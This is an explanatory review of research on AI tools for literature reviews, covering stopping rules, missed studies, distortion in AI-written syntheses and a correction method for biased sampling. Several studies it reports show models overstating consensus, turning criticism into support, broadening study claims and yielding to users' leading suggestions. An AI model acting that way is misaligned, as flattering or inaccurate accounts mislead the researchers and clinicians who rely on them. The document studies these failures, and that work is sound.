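Reviewers could stop screening before they find every study if the missing ones wouldn't change the conclusion. Norman and colleagues simulated this for 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, using software that put the articles most likely to be relevant first. On average, the reviewers could have run their main meta-analysis after screening 30% of the articles. They would have found about 70% of the relevant studies by then, and their estimates would have been off by an average of 1.3%. That is less than the discrepancy of about 2% that typically arises when a published estimate is recalculated.

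Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose two rules for stopping a review as soon as the evidence answers a yes-or-no question. They ask whether a test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, is above 75%, and whether its false positive rate is below 10%. They update the pooled estimate after each relevant study. Let θ be the threshold and *p*ᵢ the pooled estimate after *i* studies.

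The *Harmonic Shrinkage* rule draws a band around the threshold and narrows it with each new study. Screening stops when all the estimates so far lie above the band, or all lie below it:

*p*ⱼ ≥ θ + *s*(1 − θ)/*i* for every *j* ≤ *i*, or *p*ⱼ ≤ θ − *s*θ/*i* for every *j* ≤ *i*

Fletcher and Stevenson set *s*, which controls the width of the band, to 0.25. For the 75% threshold, a single study is enough to meet the stopping rule if it gives a sensitivity of at least 81.25% or at most 56.25%. After five studies, the estimates so far must all be at least 76.25% or all be at most 71.25%. If the estimates ever fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule can never be met.

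The *Confidence Boundary* rule also takes account of how uncertain the estimate is. It stops when the 95% confidence interval no longer includes the threshold:

*p*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ > θ, or *p*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ < θ

where *m*ᵢ is the margin of error. An estimate of 85%, give or take 6 points, would be enough to stop, but 80% give or take 6 would not.

Fletcher and Stevenson tried both rules on 135 results, each based on at least five studies, from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests. They counted a decision as wrong if it differed from the one all the studies together would have given. For comparison, the table includes one version of the "knee" method, a conventional rule that stops when new relevant studies become much rarer.

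| Rule | Records left unread | Relevant studies found | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is sensitivity above 75%?* | | | |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 93% | 18% | 19.3% |
| Confidence Boundary | 74% | 42% | 7.4% |
| Knee | 75% | 91% | 1.9% |
| *Is the false positive rate below 10%?* | | | |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 96% | 18% | 11.1% |
| Confidence Boundary | 85% | 31% | 3.0% |
| Knee | 75% | 91% | 0.7% |

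Both new rules usually reach the right decision from a minority of the studies, which supports the argument that high recall is often unnecessary. But they are less impressive at saving work. For sensitivity, the knee method left as many records unread as Confidence Boundary and made about a quarter as many errors. Confidence Boundary left more records unread than the knee method only for the false positive rate, where it also made more errors.

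The rule also tends to stop too soon. Fletcher and Stevenson's figures imply that even the full set of studies could settle the sensitivity question for only 58% of the results, because the final confidence interval for the rest still included 75%. Yet the rule stopped early for 78%, so for at least a fifth of the results it treated the question as settled when the full evidence left it open. This is probably because the rule recalculates the interval after every study, so it can clear the threshold by luck, as can recall estimates that reviewers recompute after every batch.

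### How contrary must a missing study be?

If a review has pooled its results, a checker can calculate what a missing study would have to show to change the conclusion. In the ten-trial example, suppose that each of the four favourable trials found a 5-point improvement over placebo on a symptom scale, each of the six null trials found a 1-point improvement, and every trial had a standard error of 2 points. The tool found the four favourable trials and one null trial, so its pooled estimate is (4 × 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 6.0.

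Adding a missing trial gives a new estimate:

*P*′ = (*W* × *P* + *w* × *y*) / (*W* + *w*)

Here *P* is the old estimate, *W* is the total weight of the trials behind it, *y* is the missing trial's result and *w* is its weight. If each trial the tool found has a weight of 1, then *W* is 5, and a missing trial with ten times as many patients has a weight of about 10. The table shows how low the missing trial's result would have to be to change three conclusions. Negative numbers mean patients did worse on the drug than on placebo.

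| Size of the missing trial | To bring the pooled effect below 3 points | To make it non-significant | To bring it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | −3.0 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| 5 times as large | 1.8 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| 10 times as large | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.1 |

A single missing trial of ordinary size is very unlikely to reverse this result, because it would have to find that the drug made patients 21 points worse. A trial that found exactly no effect could never reverse the result, and would need to be about 24 times as large as the others to make it non-significant.

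Adding the five trials that the tool actually missed would lower the estimate to 2.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.8, which would still support the conclusion that the drug works. But if doctors think that an improvement of less than 3 points isn't worth the side effects, only the incomplete review would lead them to recommend the drug. A checker therefore has to decide which conclusion needs to hold before testing whether the missed studies change it.

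This calculation assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial. Many meta-analyses allow the effect to vary. In those, a strongly contrary trial also widens the interval, so the result can lose significance sooner, and a very large trial gets less weight. The checker also has to guess what the missing studies found, which is a harder problem. The overlap between two searches may suggest how many studies are missing, but not their results.

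### A stable result from a different set of studies

Many meta-analyses include a leave-one-out check, which removes each study in turn and recalculates the estimate. This can show that a result depends heavily on one of the included studies, but it can't show how a missing study would change the result.

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that searches for studies, screens them and pools the results. The paper tests the system on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, and compares its answer with the one in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). Both papers report the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

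| | Human meta-analysis | AI meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 (5 in common) |
| Pooled effect (*g*) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

The human analysis found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, while the AI analysis found the models' messages more persuasive. Removing any one study from the AI analysis left its estimate between about 0.13 and 0.16, so the estimate looked stable.

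Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier research used for reanalyses. But a reader asking whether language models persuade better than people would have gotten a different answer from each. Omissions only partly explain this difference. The AI system missed two of the seven studies, one because it couldn't readily obtain the PDF, but it also added three. The human analysis's lead author considered one of these irrelevant, and another came out after the human search had ended. The numbers extracted from the shared studies also differed somewhat.

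A larger test suggests that finding more studies doesn't necessarily lead to better conclusions. In *MetaSyn* (2026), Xie, Su and colleagues gave AI systems the questions behind 86 published meta-analyses and a fixed collection of articles. The systems' reports listed between 27% and 51% of the expected studies, and their conclusions matched the direction of the published ones (positive, negative or mixed) 51% to 62% of the time. The systems with the lowest and highest coverage both matched 51% of the time, so listing nearly twice as many studies apparently brought no improvement on this measure. With only 86 questions, though, differences of a few points could be chance.

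### Questions that one paper can settle

The main objection to checking stability is that many reviews have no pooled estimate to recalculate. The conclusion of a narrative review comes from the writer's judgement, so no formula can show how one more paper would affect it. A checker could score each study by which side it supports and how strongly, but that is a much rougher measure. Even between systematic reviews, the method of summarising can matter more than the missing papers. *The art and science of study identification* compares two reviews and concludes that adding the studies each had omitted would probably not have changed either one's results. The reviews most likely reached different findings because they summarised the evidence differently.

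A paper missing from a survey of methods may describe the method the reader should have used. Including forty papers on worse methods doesn't make up for the omission, because the reader wants the best one.

Marshall and colleagues note that small or hard-to-find studies may be important for reviews of side effects. They add that the width of the confidence interval is critical when a review asks whether two treatments are equally good, so losing studies can matter even if the estimate stays the same.

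The argument for stability fails when a review claims that something doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to a theory or a report of a particular side effect. One paper is enough to refute such a claim, however many others are consistent with it. The same is true when a scientist asks whether anyone has already run a certain experiment. If a tool finds 99 of the 100 relevant papers but misses the one that describes the experiment, it will wrongly report that nobody has run it, despite its 99% recall.

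## How do AI-written reviews distort what the literature says?

A tool that has every relevant paper can still write a misleading review. To test the writing separately from the searching, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave PDFs of all 102 articles on the Spanish plume to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code and to NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers only from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article and, in a separate task, wrote a synthesis of the whole literature.

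### Passing mentions

For the database, each tool had to separate the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length from the 84 that only mention it, as the published review had.

| Tool | Substantial articles recognised (of 18) | Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 18 | 66 (79%) |
| NotebookLM | 18 | 65 (77%) |
| Claude Code | 18 | 34 (40%) |

According to Codex's database, 84 of the 102 articles discuss the plume at length, more than four times the published figure. A review based on that database would make the topic look far better studied than it is.

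Checking quotations would not reveal the problem. Codex supplied quotations from 100 articles and Claude Code from 101, and all of them matched the articles word for word. But an accurate quotation can come from an article that uses the phrase once, so it doesn't show how much of the article is about the plume.

Al Kalbani and colleagues counted every label that differed from the published review's as an error, including any borderline cases where a second expert might have agreed with the tool. Such cases may explain some of the errors, but probably not 66 out of 84.

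### Criticism that turns into support

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested tone by removing sentences from published papers and having models write replacements. They used 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, which contained 63,944 passages that cite other work. For each passage, the test had three steps:

1. The researchers replaced the citing sentence with a placeholder. They kept the sentence on either side, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year.
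2. A model suggested as many real papers as the original sentence had cited, and wrote a new sentence citing them.
3. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the original and the new sentence separately, without seeing the titles of the cited papers. A citation could be supporting (the cited work backs up the paper's claims or approach), contrasting (it disagrees, or is a rival method) or just a mention.

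In the human-written sentences, 21% of citations were supporting, 19% were contrasting and 60% were mentions. All six models wrote fewer contrasting citations (11% to 17%), and five of the six wrote more supporting ones (up to 41%). The models replaced contrasting sentences with supporting ones 12.5% to 31% of the time, but replaced supporting sentences with contrasting ones only 4% to 8% of the time.

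In one case, the human authors cited work showing that language models lack a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper in its place and wrote that language models can show this ability.

An LLM judge might read machine-written sentences as more favourable to the work they cite, so Liu and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' sentences, between 5% and 10%. Three people also labelled a sample of 90 human-written sentences, and their majority vote matched Gemini's label 73% of the time. For the 77 sentences they could compare with GPT-5.1's version, their majority vote showed contrasting citations falling from 26% to 18% and supporting ones rising from 37% to 55%. The fall in contrasting citations is about six sentences, so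 this check is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

All six models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku) are now out of date. Newer models may do better, but web search alone doesn't seem to help. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, about 11% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting when it wrote from memory, and 10% when it used live search.

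This task differs from writing a review in ways that could exaggerate the problem. The models had to guess the point of a missing sentence, and a neutral or friendly sentence is a reasonable guess if the surrounding text gives no hint of disagreement. However, showing GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the abstract made almost no difference. Many contrasting citations in AI papers also refer to rival methods that the authors claim to have beaten. A literature review has no method to promote, so 19% may be the wrong target for it. But a review that softened criticism as often as these models did would make researchers seem to agree more than they do.

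### Famous papers

In the same experiment, human authors cited newer and less famous work when they disagreed with it. The papers they contrasted with their own averaged 322 citations and 2.25 years in age, compared with 583 citations and 2.93 years for the papers they cited in support.

The models' bias toward highly cited papers was strongest in supporting citations, where DeepSeek's choices had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices and GPT-5.1's had 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose papers with fewer citations than the human choices. But the papers the models cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people cited. A review with both biases would tend to support its claims with highly cited papers and miss recent, little-known work that disputes them.

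Some of this preference probably comes from memory. A model without search can cite only papers it remembers, and it is likely to remember famous ones best. Liu and colleagues matched between 40% and 82% of references to database records, depending on the model, and dropped the rest. Of 100 unmatched GPT-5.1 references they examined, 28 were fabricated and 51 were real works with garbled titles. If the models garbled the titles of obscure papers more often than those of famous ones, dropping these references would make the preference look stronger than it was. The test with live search measured only tone, so it doesn't show whether searching reduces the preference for famous papers.

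### "Absolute consensus"

For the Spanish plume synthesis, Al Kalbani and colleagues prompted the tools to cover ten themes, including areas of agreement, and not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM nevertheless wrote of "absolute consensus" and described the plume as the "primary driver" of Europe's most severe summer storm hazards. One of the two experts who assessed the syntheses challenged both phrases, and the other noticed that all three tools used unusually strong language about areas of agreement. Asking for these areas may have led the tools to overstate how much the articles agreed.

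Another synthesis error came from the literature. The 1968 article that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles call the plume itself moist, and one synthesis repeated that description. A citation checker would have found support for it, and only someone who knew the original definition was likely to object.

### Summaries that widen a study's claims

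Overstatement can begin with a single paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of change:

- The summary drops a limit on who or what the finding covers, so that a result about the participants becomes a claim about a whole category.
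- It changes the past tense to the present, so "lowered the risk" becomes "lowers the risk".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One study found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks and adding a claim about safety.

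The table shows how often four models made a broader claim than the original when summarising 100 medical abstracts in March 2025.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse and, across the whole study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced those odds by 76%, but many chat interfaces don't let users change it.

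AI-written reviews may distort the literature partly because models misread the original claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted unquantified statements, such as "parental warmth is protective", more broadly than the authors may have intended.

Some of the broader claims may be sound. Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness to the original text and did not judge whether the evidence justified a wider claim. For example, they counted a claim as broader when coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became coffee "does not" increase them, a change few readers would call misleading. A literature review can also justify a broader claim than any of its sources could alone, for example by combining ten trials from different countries.

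### Overstatement in whole reports

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer systems on reports that draw on many sources. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as materially overstated, and 4 or more as severely overstated.

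These are the results for one set of 65 research questions:

| System | Conclusions overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

(QUEST and DR Tulu are open-source research agents. The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search.)

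One of the worst-scoring conclusions was that a new method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differs between institutions. The cited papers showed only that the method reduces the problem. Other conclusions combined separate findings without support. One report cited three techniques that each make a model more efficient to run and concluded that they would work together, though none of its sources included a test of the combination.

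The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. A human annotator who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's overstatement verdicts, and two annotators gave the same score just 58% of the time. These disagreements make it hard to say whether Opus 5.5 overstated half of its conclusions or a third, but they seem unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 93%. The scores are also based only on documents that the report cited, so a conclusion can get a perfect score even if the search missed all the contrary evidence.

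This was partly because the agents rarely read their sources in full. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had each model rewrite its reports with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both.

| Conclusions overstated | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
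|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. This could be because the models were newer or because the instructions specifically addressed the strength of claims.

### Answers that give only one side

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (August 2025) put 168 questions from a debate website to several AI search systems. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question, and overconfident if it was one-sided and also used very confident language.

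| Deep research agent | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 15% |
| YouChat | 63% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini | 80% | 11% |
| Copilot (Think Deeper) | 95% | 0% |

Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never very confident, so a cautious tone is no sign that a report has considered both sides.

Some answers may lack an opposing point because they make few points overall. Gemini and Copilot averaged only about three to five relevant statements per answer. GPT-5 averaged more than 120, so this is a less likely explanation for its 55%. An LLM judge labeled the statements as for or against. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no human check of those labels, although they did check the judge's ratings of confidence.

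The larger problem is that the questions were leading. One of them, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", asks for only one side of the argument. GPT-5's agent argued for a ban on bottled water when the researchers asked why we should ban it, but when they asked why we should not, it argued that bottled water has a smaller environmental footprint than other packaged drinks and protects people whose tap water is unsafe. Without neutral versions of the questions, the test can't show how many answers were one-sided because of the wording.

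### Do leading questions change the evidence?

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models that answer health questions from retrieved documents. The models were right most often when the question leaned towards the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned towards a wrong one. The order was the same for every model and dataset.

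A leading question could cause this by changing what the model finds or how it uses what it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured these effects separately. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that the models could not answer from memory. Each agent could make up to eight tool calls to search a collection and open documents. The researchers compared runs in which the user suggested a wrong answer with runs in which the user suggested nothing. The table shows the drop in percentage points, with negative numbers where the agent did slightly better after the wrong suggestion.

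| Model | Drop in correct answers | Drop in searches that returned any contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The suggestion made the two GPT-5.6 models much less likely to find evidence that contradicted the user. Xiao and colleagues point out that a report written after such a search may still faithfully summarise everything the agent read. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found contrary evidence as often as before but gave more wrong answers. The three larger Claude models were essentially unaffected.

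GPT-5.6 was the least prone to overstatement in Singha Roy and colleagues' test but the most easily misled here, so a tool that avoids one kind of distortion may be prone to another.

The order of search results also affected the models' answers, this time including Opus 5's. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first results page, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Putting the misleading document first made Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

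When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the correct document, but in 43% of the runs where it didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time, even though it nearly always opened the correct document.

These agents had only three tool calls, and most documents were a sentence or two long. A deep research tool can search far more, and a real research question seldom has one right answer, so the effects on a literature review could be much smaller. The experiments do show that a user's wording can influence which evidence an agent finds.

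### Slanting a text the model already has

A user can also influence how a review is written without affecting the search. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two older models, o1 and Llama 3.3, summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in different roles, such as judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer. The summaries written for defence lawyers left out more facts than the neutral ones. Annotators with Swiss legal training, who read only five criminal cases, judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries.

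It is less clear that the models created this slant by choosing favourable facts. The defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, compared with a gap of about 5 points in summaries with no assigned role. The slant that the annotators noticed may therefore have come more from the arguments and wording. The researchers had also partly asked for it, because their prompt told the model, as defence lawyer, to present arguments that would help the client.

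### How human authors compare

Human authors are also biased in what they cite. In the human-written papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 9.8% of supporting citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with 7.3% of contrasting ones. For the models, the figure was at most 1.6% for any type of citation. These rates are rough, because the researchers could trace a connection between the citing and cited authors for only about a quarter of the human citations and fewer of the models'. The pattern could also be innocent, since people may know their collaborators' work best and agree with it for good reasons. Still, authors promoting their friends is less of a concern with an AI tool.

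Overgeneralisation is common in human writing too. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 54% already contained at least one generalised conclusion. The models made the problem worse. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Specialists writing for other specialists are a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

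Neither Singha Roy and colleagues nor Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored human-written reports, so their results don't show whether a person answering the same questions would have overstated less or covered both sides more often.

### Distortion or judgement?

Every review gives some studies more room than others, and two experts can disagree about the right balance without either being wrong. Al Kalbani and colleagues' synthesis experiment shows how large such disagreements can be. Two experts on severe storms rated the three syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. For each of the ten themes, they scored each one from 1 to 5 for writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness.

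| Synthesis | Articles cited (of 102) | Substantial articles cited (of 18) | Reviewer A's mean | Reviewer B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 | 13 | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 | 4.32 | 2.82 |

Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude Code's synthesis and ranked Codex's last, though having led the published review may have affected Reviewer A's ratings. Reviewer B ranked Codex's first, but the three were practically tied. The two reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time. Both rated every synthesis higher on accuracy than on insight.

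The number of articles cited isn't enough to determine which synthesis was best. Claude Code cited 77% of the collection, including all 18 substantial articles, but fewer than a quarter of the articles it cited were substantial. Nearly half of the articles Codex cited were substantial, but it left out five of the 18, including four of the six published from 2020 onward. A newcomer might prefer Codex's shorter list, while someone tracing every use of the term would want Claude Code's longer one.

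A claim of "absolute consensus" is a different kind of fault because the articles can show that it is false, whatever the reader needs. One-sidedness is harder to classify. If nearly all the evidence supports one answer, a review that gives both sides equal space is misleading, although *DeepTRACE* would count it as balanced.

In the ten-trial example, giving the six null trials only half a sentence could be sound judgement if they were tiny and badly run, but it would be a distortion if they were as large and well run as the others.

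## How can one-sided evidence be detected?

In the ten-trial example, the tool read five trials that made the drug look better than all ten would have. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate what a full set of documents would show from the few that a tool read. Their method needs records that usually only the tool's developer could keep, so readers have to rely on rougher checks, such as rewording the question to suggest the opposite answer or counting how many studies support each conclusion.

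### Why the documents read are a biased sample

The method gives each document an evidence direction, *Y*, a number from −1 to 1 that says which side of a claim the document supports and how strongly. The *candidate-pool average* is the mean direction of all *N* documents that the tool could have used:

θ = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) / *N*

The *average over documents read* includes only the documents the tool opened. In this example, a trial scores 1 if it found a benefit and 0 if it detected no difference. The pool average for the ten trials is 4/10, or 0.4, while the average for the five the tool read is 4/5, or 0.8.

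Xiao and colleagues scored medical studies by taking the probability that a study reported a significant increase in an outcome and subtracting the probability that it reported a significant decrease. The score doesn't measure how large the effect was or whether an increase is good for the patient.

What a tool reads early affects what it searches for next, so it doesn't sample documents at random, and the average over those it reads can be biased. To show this, researchers ran an agent in pairs. Both runs started with the same query and the same documents, but one ranked supporting documents first and the other ranked opposing documents first. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 64% of pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75%.

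### The correction

The formula starts from a prediction for every document and adjusts it using the documents that the tool read:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* × *p*ₜ × *s*ₜ)

- *m̄* is the average predicted direction of all *N* documents. A separate model makes these predictions before the search begins.
- *Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ is the prediction error for the document that the tool read in round *t*.
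- *p*ₜ is the probability that the tool would select that document in that round.
- *s*ₜ is the probability that the search would continue as far as round *t*.
- *K* is the maximum number of rounds. The sum covers only the rounds that took place.

Dividing by *p*ₜ gives more weight to documents the tool was unlikely to open, because they represent others it usually skips. Dividing by *s*ₜ does the same for late rounds. If half of all searches stop before round three, an error found in round three counts double.

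Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for each of the ten trials, and the tool reads only one. The tool has a 20% chance of reading each of the four favourable trials, but a 3.3% chance of reading each of the six null ones.

| Trial opened | Chance | Average over documents read | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable one | 80% | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 / (10 × 0.2) = 0.75 |
| A null one | 20% | 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 / (10 × 0.033) = −1.0 |
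| Mean over many searches | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Over many searches, the corrected estimate averages 0.4, which is the true pool average.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the predictions are fixed before the search, the logged probabilities are the ones the tool used, and every document and every round has some chance of being reached. The predictions can be poor because the expected weighted error in each round equals the average error across the whole pool. Adding the weighted error to *m̄* therefore cancels the mistakes in the predictions on average.

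An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single search, which in this example would give either 0.75 or −1.0. The researchers' full method, CESS, therefore moves the estimate part of the way back towards *m̄* and keeps it between −1 and 1. Moving it halfway would give 0.625 or −0.25, which average 0.45. This makes the estimate slightly biased but much less variable.

### Did the correction work?

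The medical test used 200 questions from a systematic-review benchmark, with 3,169 studies in their pools. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, made four selections per search. In another test, Open Deep Research, a public agent, searched a fixed collection of documents about 36 debate claims. The main results from that test use the agent's first two selections.

In the table, "error" is the estimate's average distance from the pool average, and "order" is how much the estimate changed between the supporting-first and opposing-first rankings. Lower is better for both.

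| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: order | Public agent: error | Public agent: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction without search | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction before shrinking | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% with the public agent, compared with the average over documents read. It also reduced sensitivity to document order by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively.

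Most of the 60.1% improvement came from the predictions. Predicting every document's direction without reading any of them gave an error of 0.240, almost as low as CESS's 0.229. On the medical questions, the correction did slightly worse than the plain average until the researchers shrank it.

A longer test on the debate claims, with up to ten rounds, was also less favourable to CESS. The researchers compared it with a simple alternative that takes the average over the documents read and moves it three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer on earlier questions. The alternative had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for CESS. CESS also put the conclusion in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the plain average. CESS was still less sensitive to document order than the simple alternative.

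A corrected estimate can't show how biased a tool's search was. If one tool samples the ten trials fairly and another mostly reads the favourable ones, a perfect correction gives 0.4 for both. Measuring the bias requires changing how the tool searches and comparing the results. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs by replacing the agent's document choices with random ones, its stopping decisions with a fixed length, or both. When they repeated the experiment, the effect of document choice on a given question was fairly consistent, but the effect of stopping decisions was not.

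### When some documents are out of reach

If the search could never have selected some documents, the correction can't account for them, but it is still possible to calculate a range. Let ρ be the share of the pool that the search can't reach, and let θᵣ be the average direction of the rest. Each unreachable document could score anywhere from −1 to 1, so the pool average lies between

(1 − ρ) × θᵣ − ρ and (1 − ρ) × θᵣ + ρ

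Suppose the reachable documents average 0.4 and a quarter of the pool is unreachable. The reachable documents contribute 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 to the overall average, and the unreachable ones could add or subtract up to 0.25, so the true average is between 0.05 and 0.55.

| Share unreachable | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
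| 40% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0.70 |

If 40% of the pool is unreachable, the evidence as a whole could lean against the claim. When the reachable evidence averages 0.4, this becomes possible once more than about 29% of the pool is unreachable. If half the pool is unreachable, the overall average could be zero even if the other half unanimously supports the claim.

Shares this large are realistic, because five AI tools together failed to name 44% of the articles on the Spanish plume. If 44% of a pool were unreachable, the rest would have to average more than 0.79 to establish whether the overall average is positive or negative.

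The range allows for the worst case in every unreachable document, which is often too pessimistic. If a checker can establish that no missing trial found harm, the lowest possible score for each missing trial is 0 instead of −1. The range then narrows to between 0.30 and 0.55 when 25% of documents are unreachable, and to between 0.24 and 0.64 when 40% are.

### What the method needs

The main limit of CESS is that it needs a fixed pool of documents and the probability of every choice the search made. A tool searching the live web has no fixed pool. A tool that always opens the top three results gives the others no chance of selection, so the proof's conditions aren't met. Xiao and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the public agent's search tool with software that drew documents from a fixed pool with known probabilities.

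The pool may also be incomplete. If a developer built it from the five trials that the tool found, the pool average would be 0.8, and even a perfect correction would give the same figure. The range for unreachable documents doesn't account for the missing ones, because it covers only documents that somebody knows to include in the pool.

The pool average also gives a trial of 20 people the same weight as a trial of 2,000. The method allows other weights, as long as the checker sets them beforehand.

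### Asking for the opposite conclusion

A reader without a log can ask the same question in two separate chats, saying in the first that they expect the drug to work and in the second that they expect it to do no better than a placebo. Any eligible study that appears only in the second report is an omission from the first.

Searching for both a claim and its opposite can reveal one-sided evidence, but only if the two conflict. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that automates this kind of search. A language model writes a negation of each claim, and the system searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions. In one example, the claim is that a vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, and the model's negation is that a surplus of B12 lowers it. Both statements could be true, so a search for the negation might find nothing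 that disputes the original. A better opposite would be that a deficiency has no effect on homocysteine.

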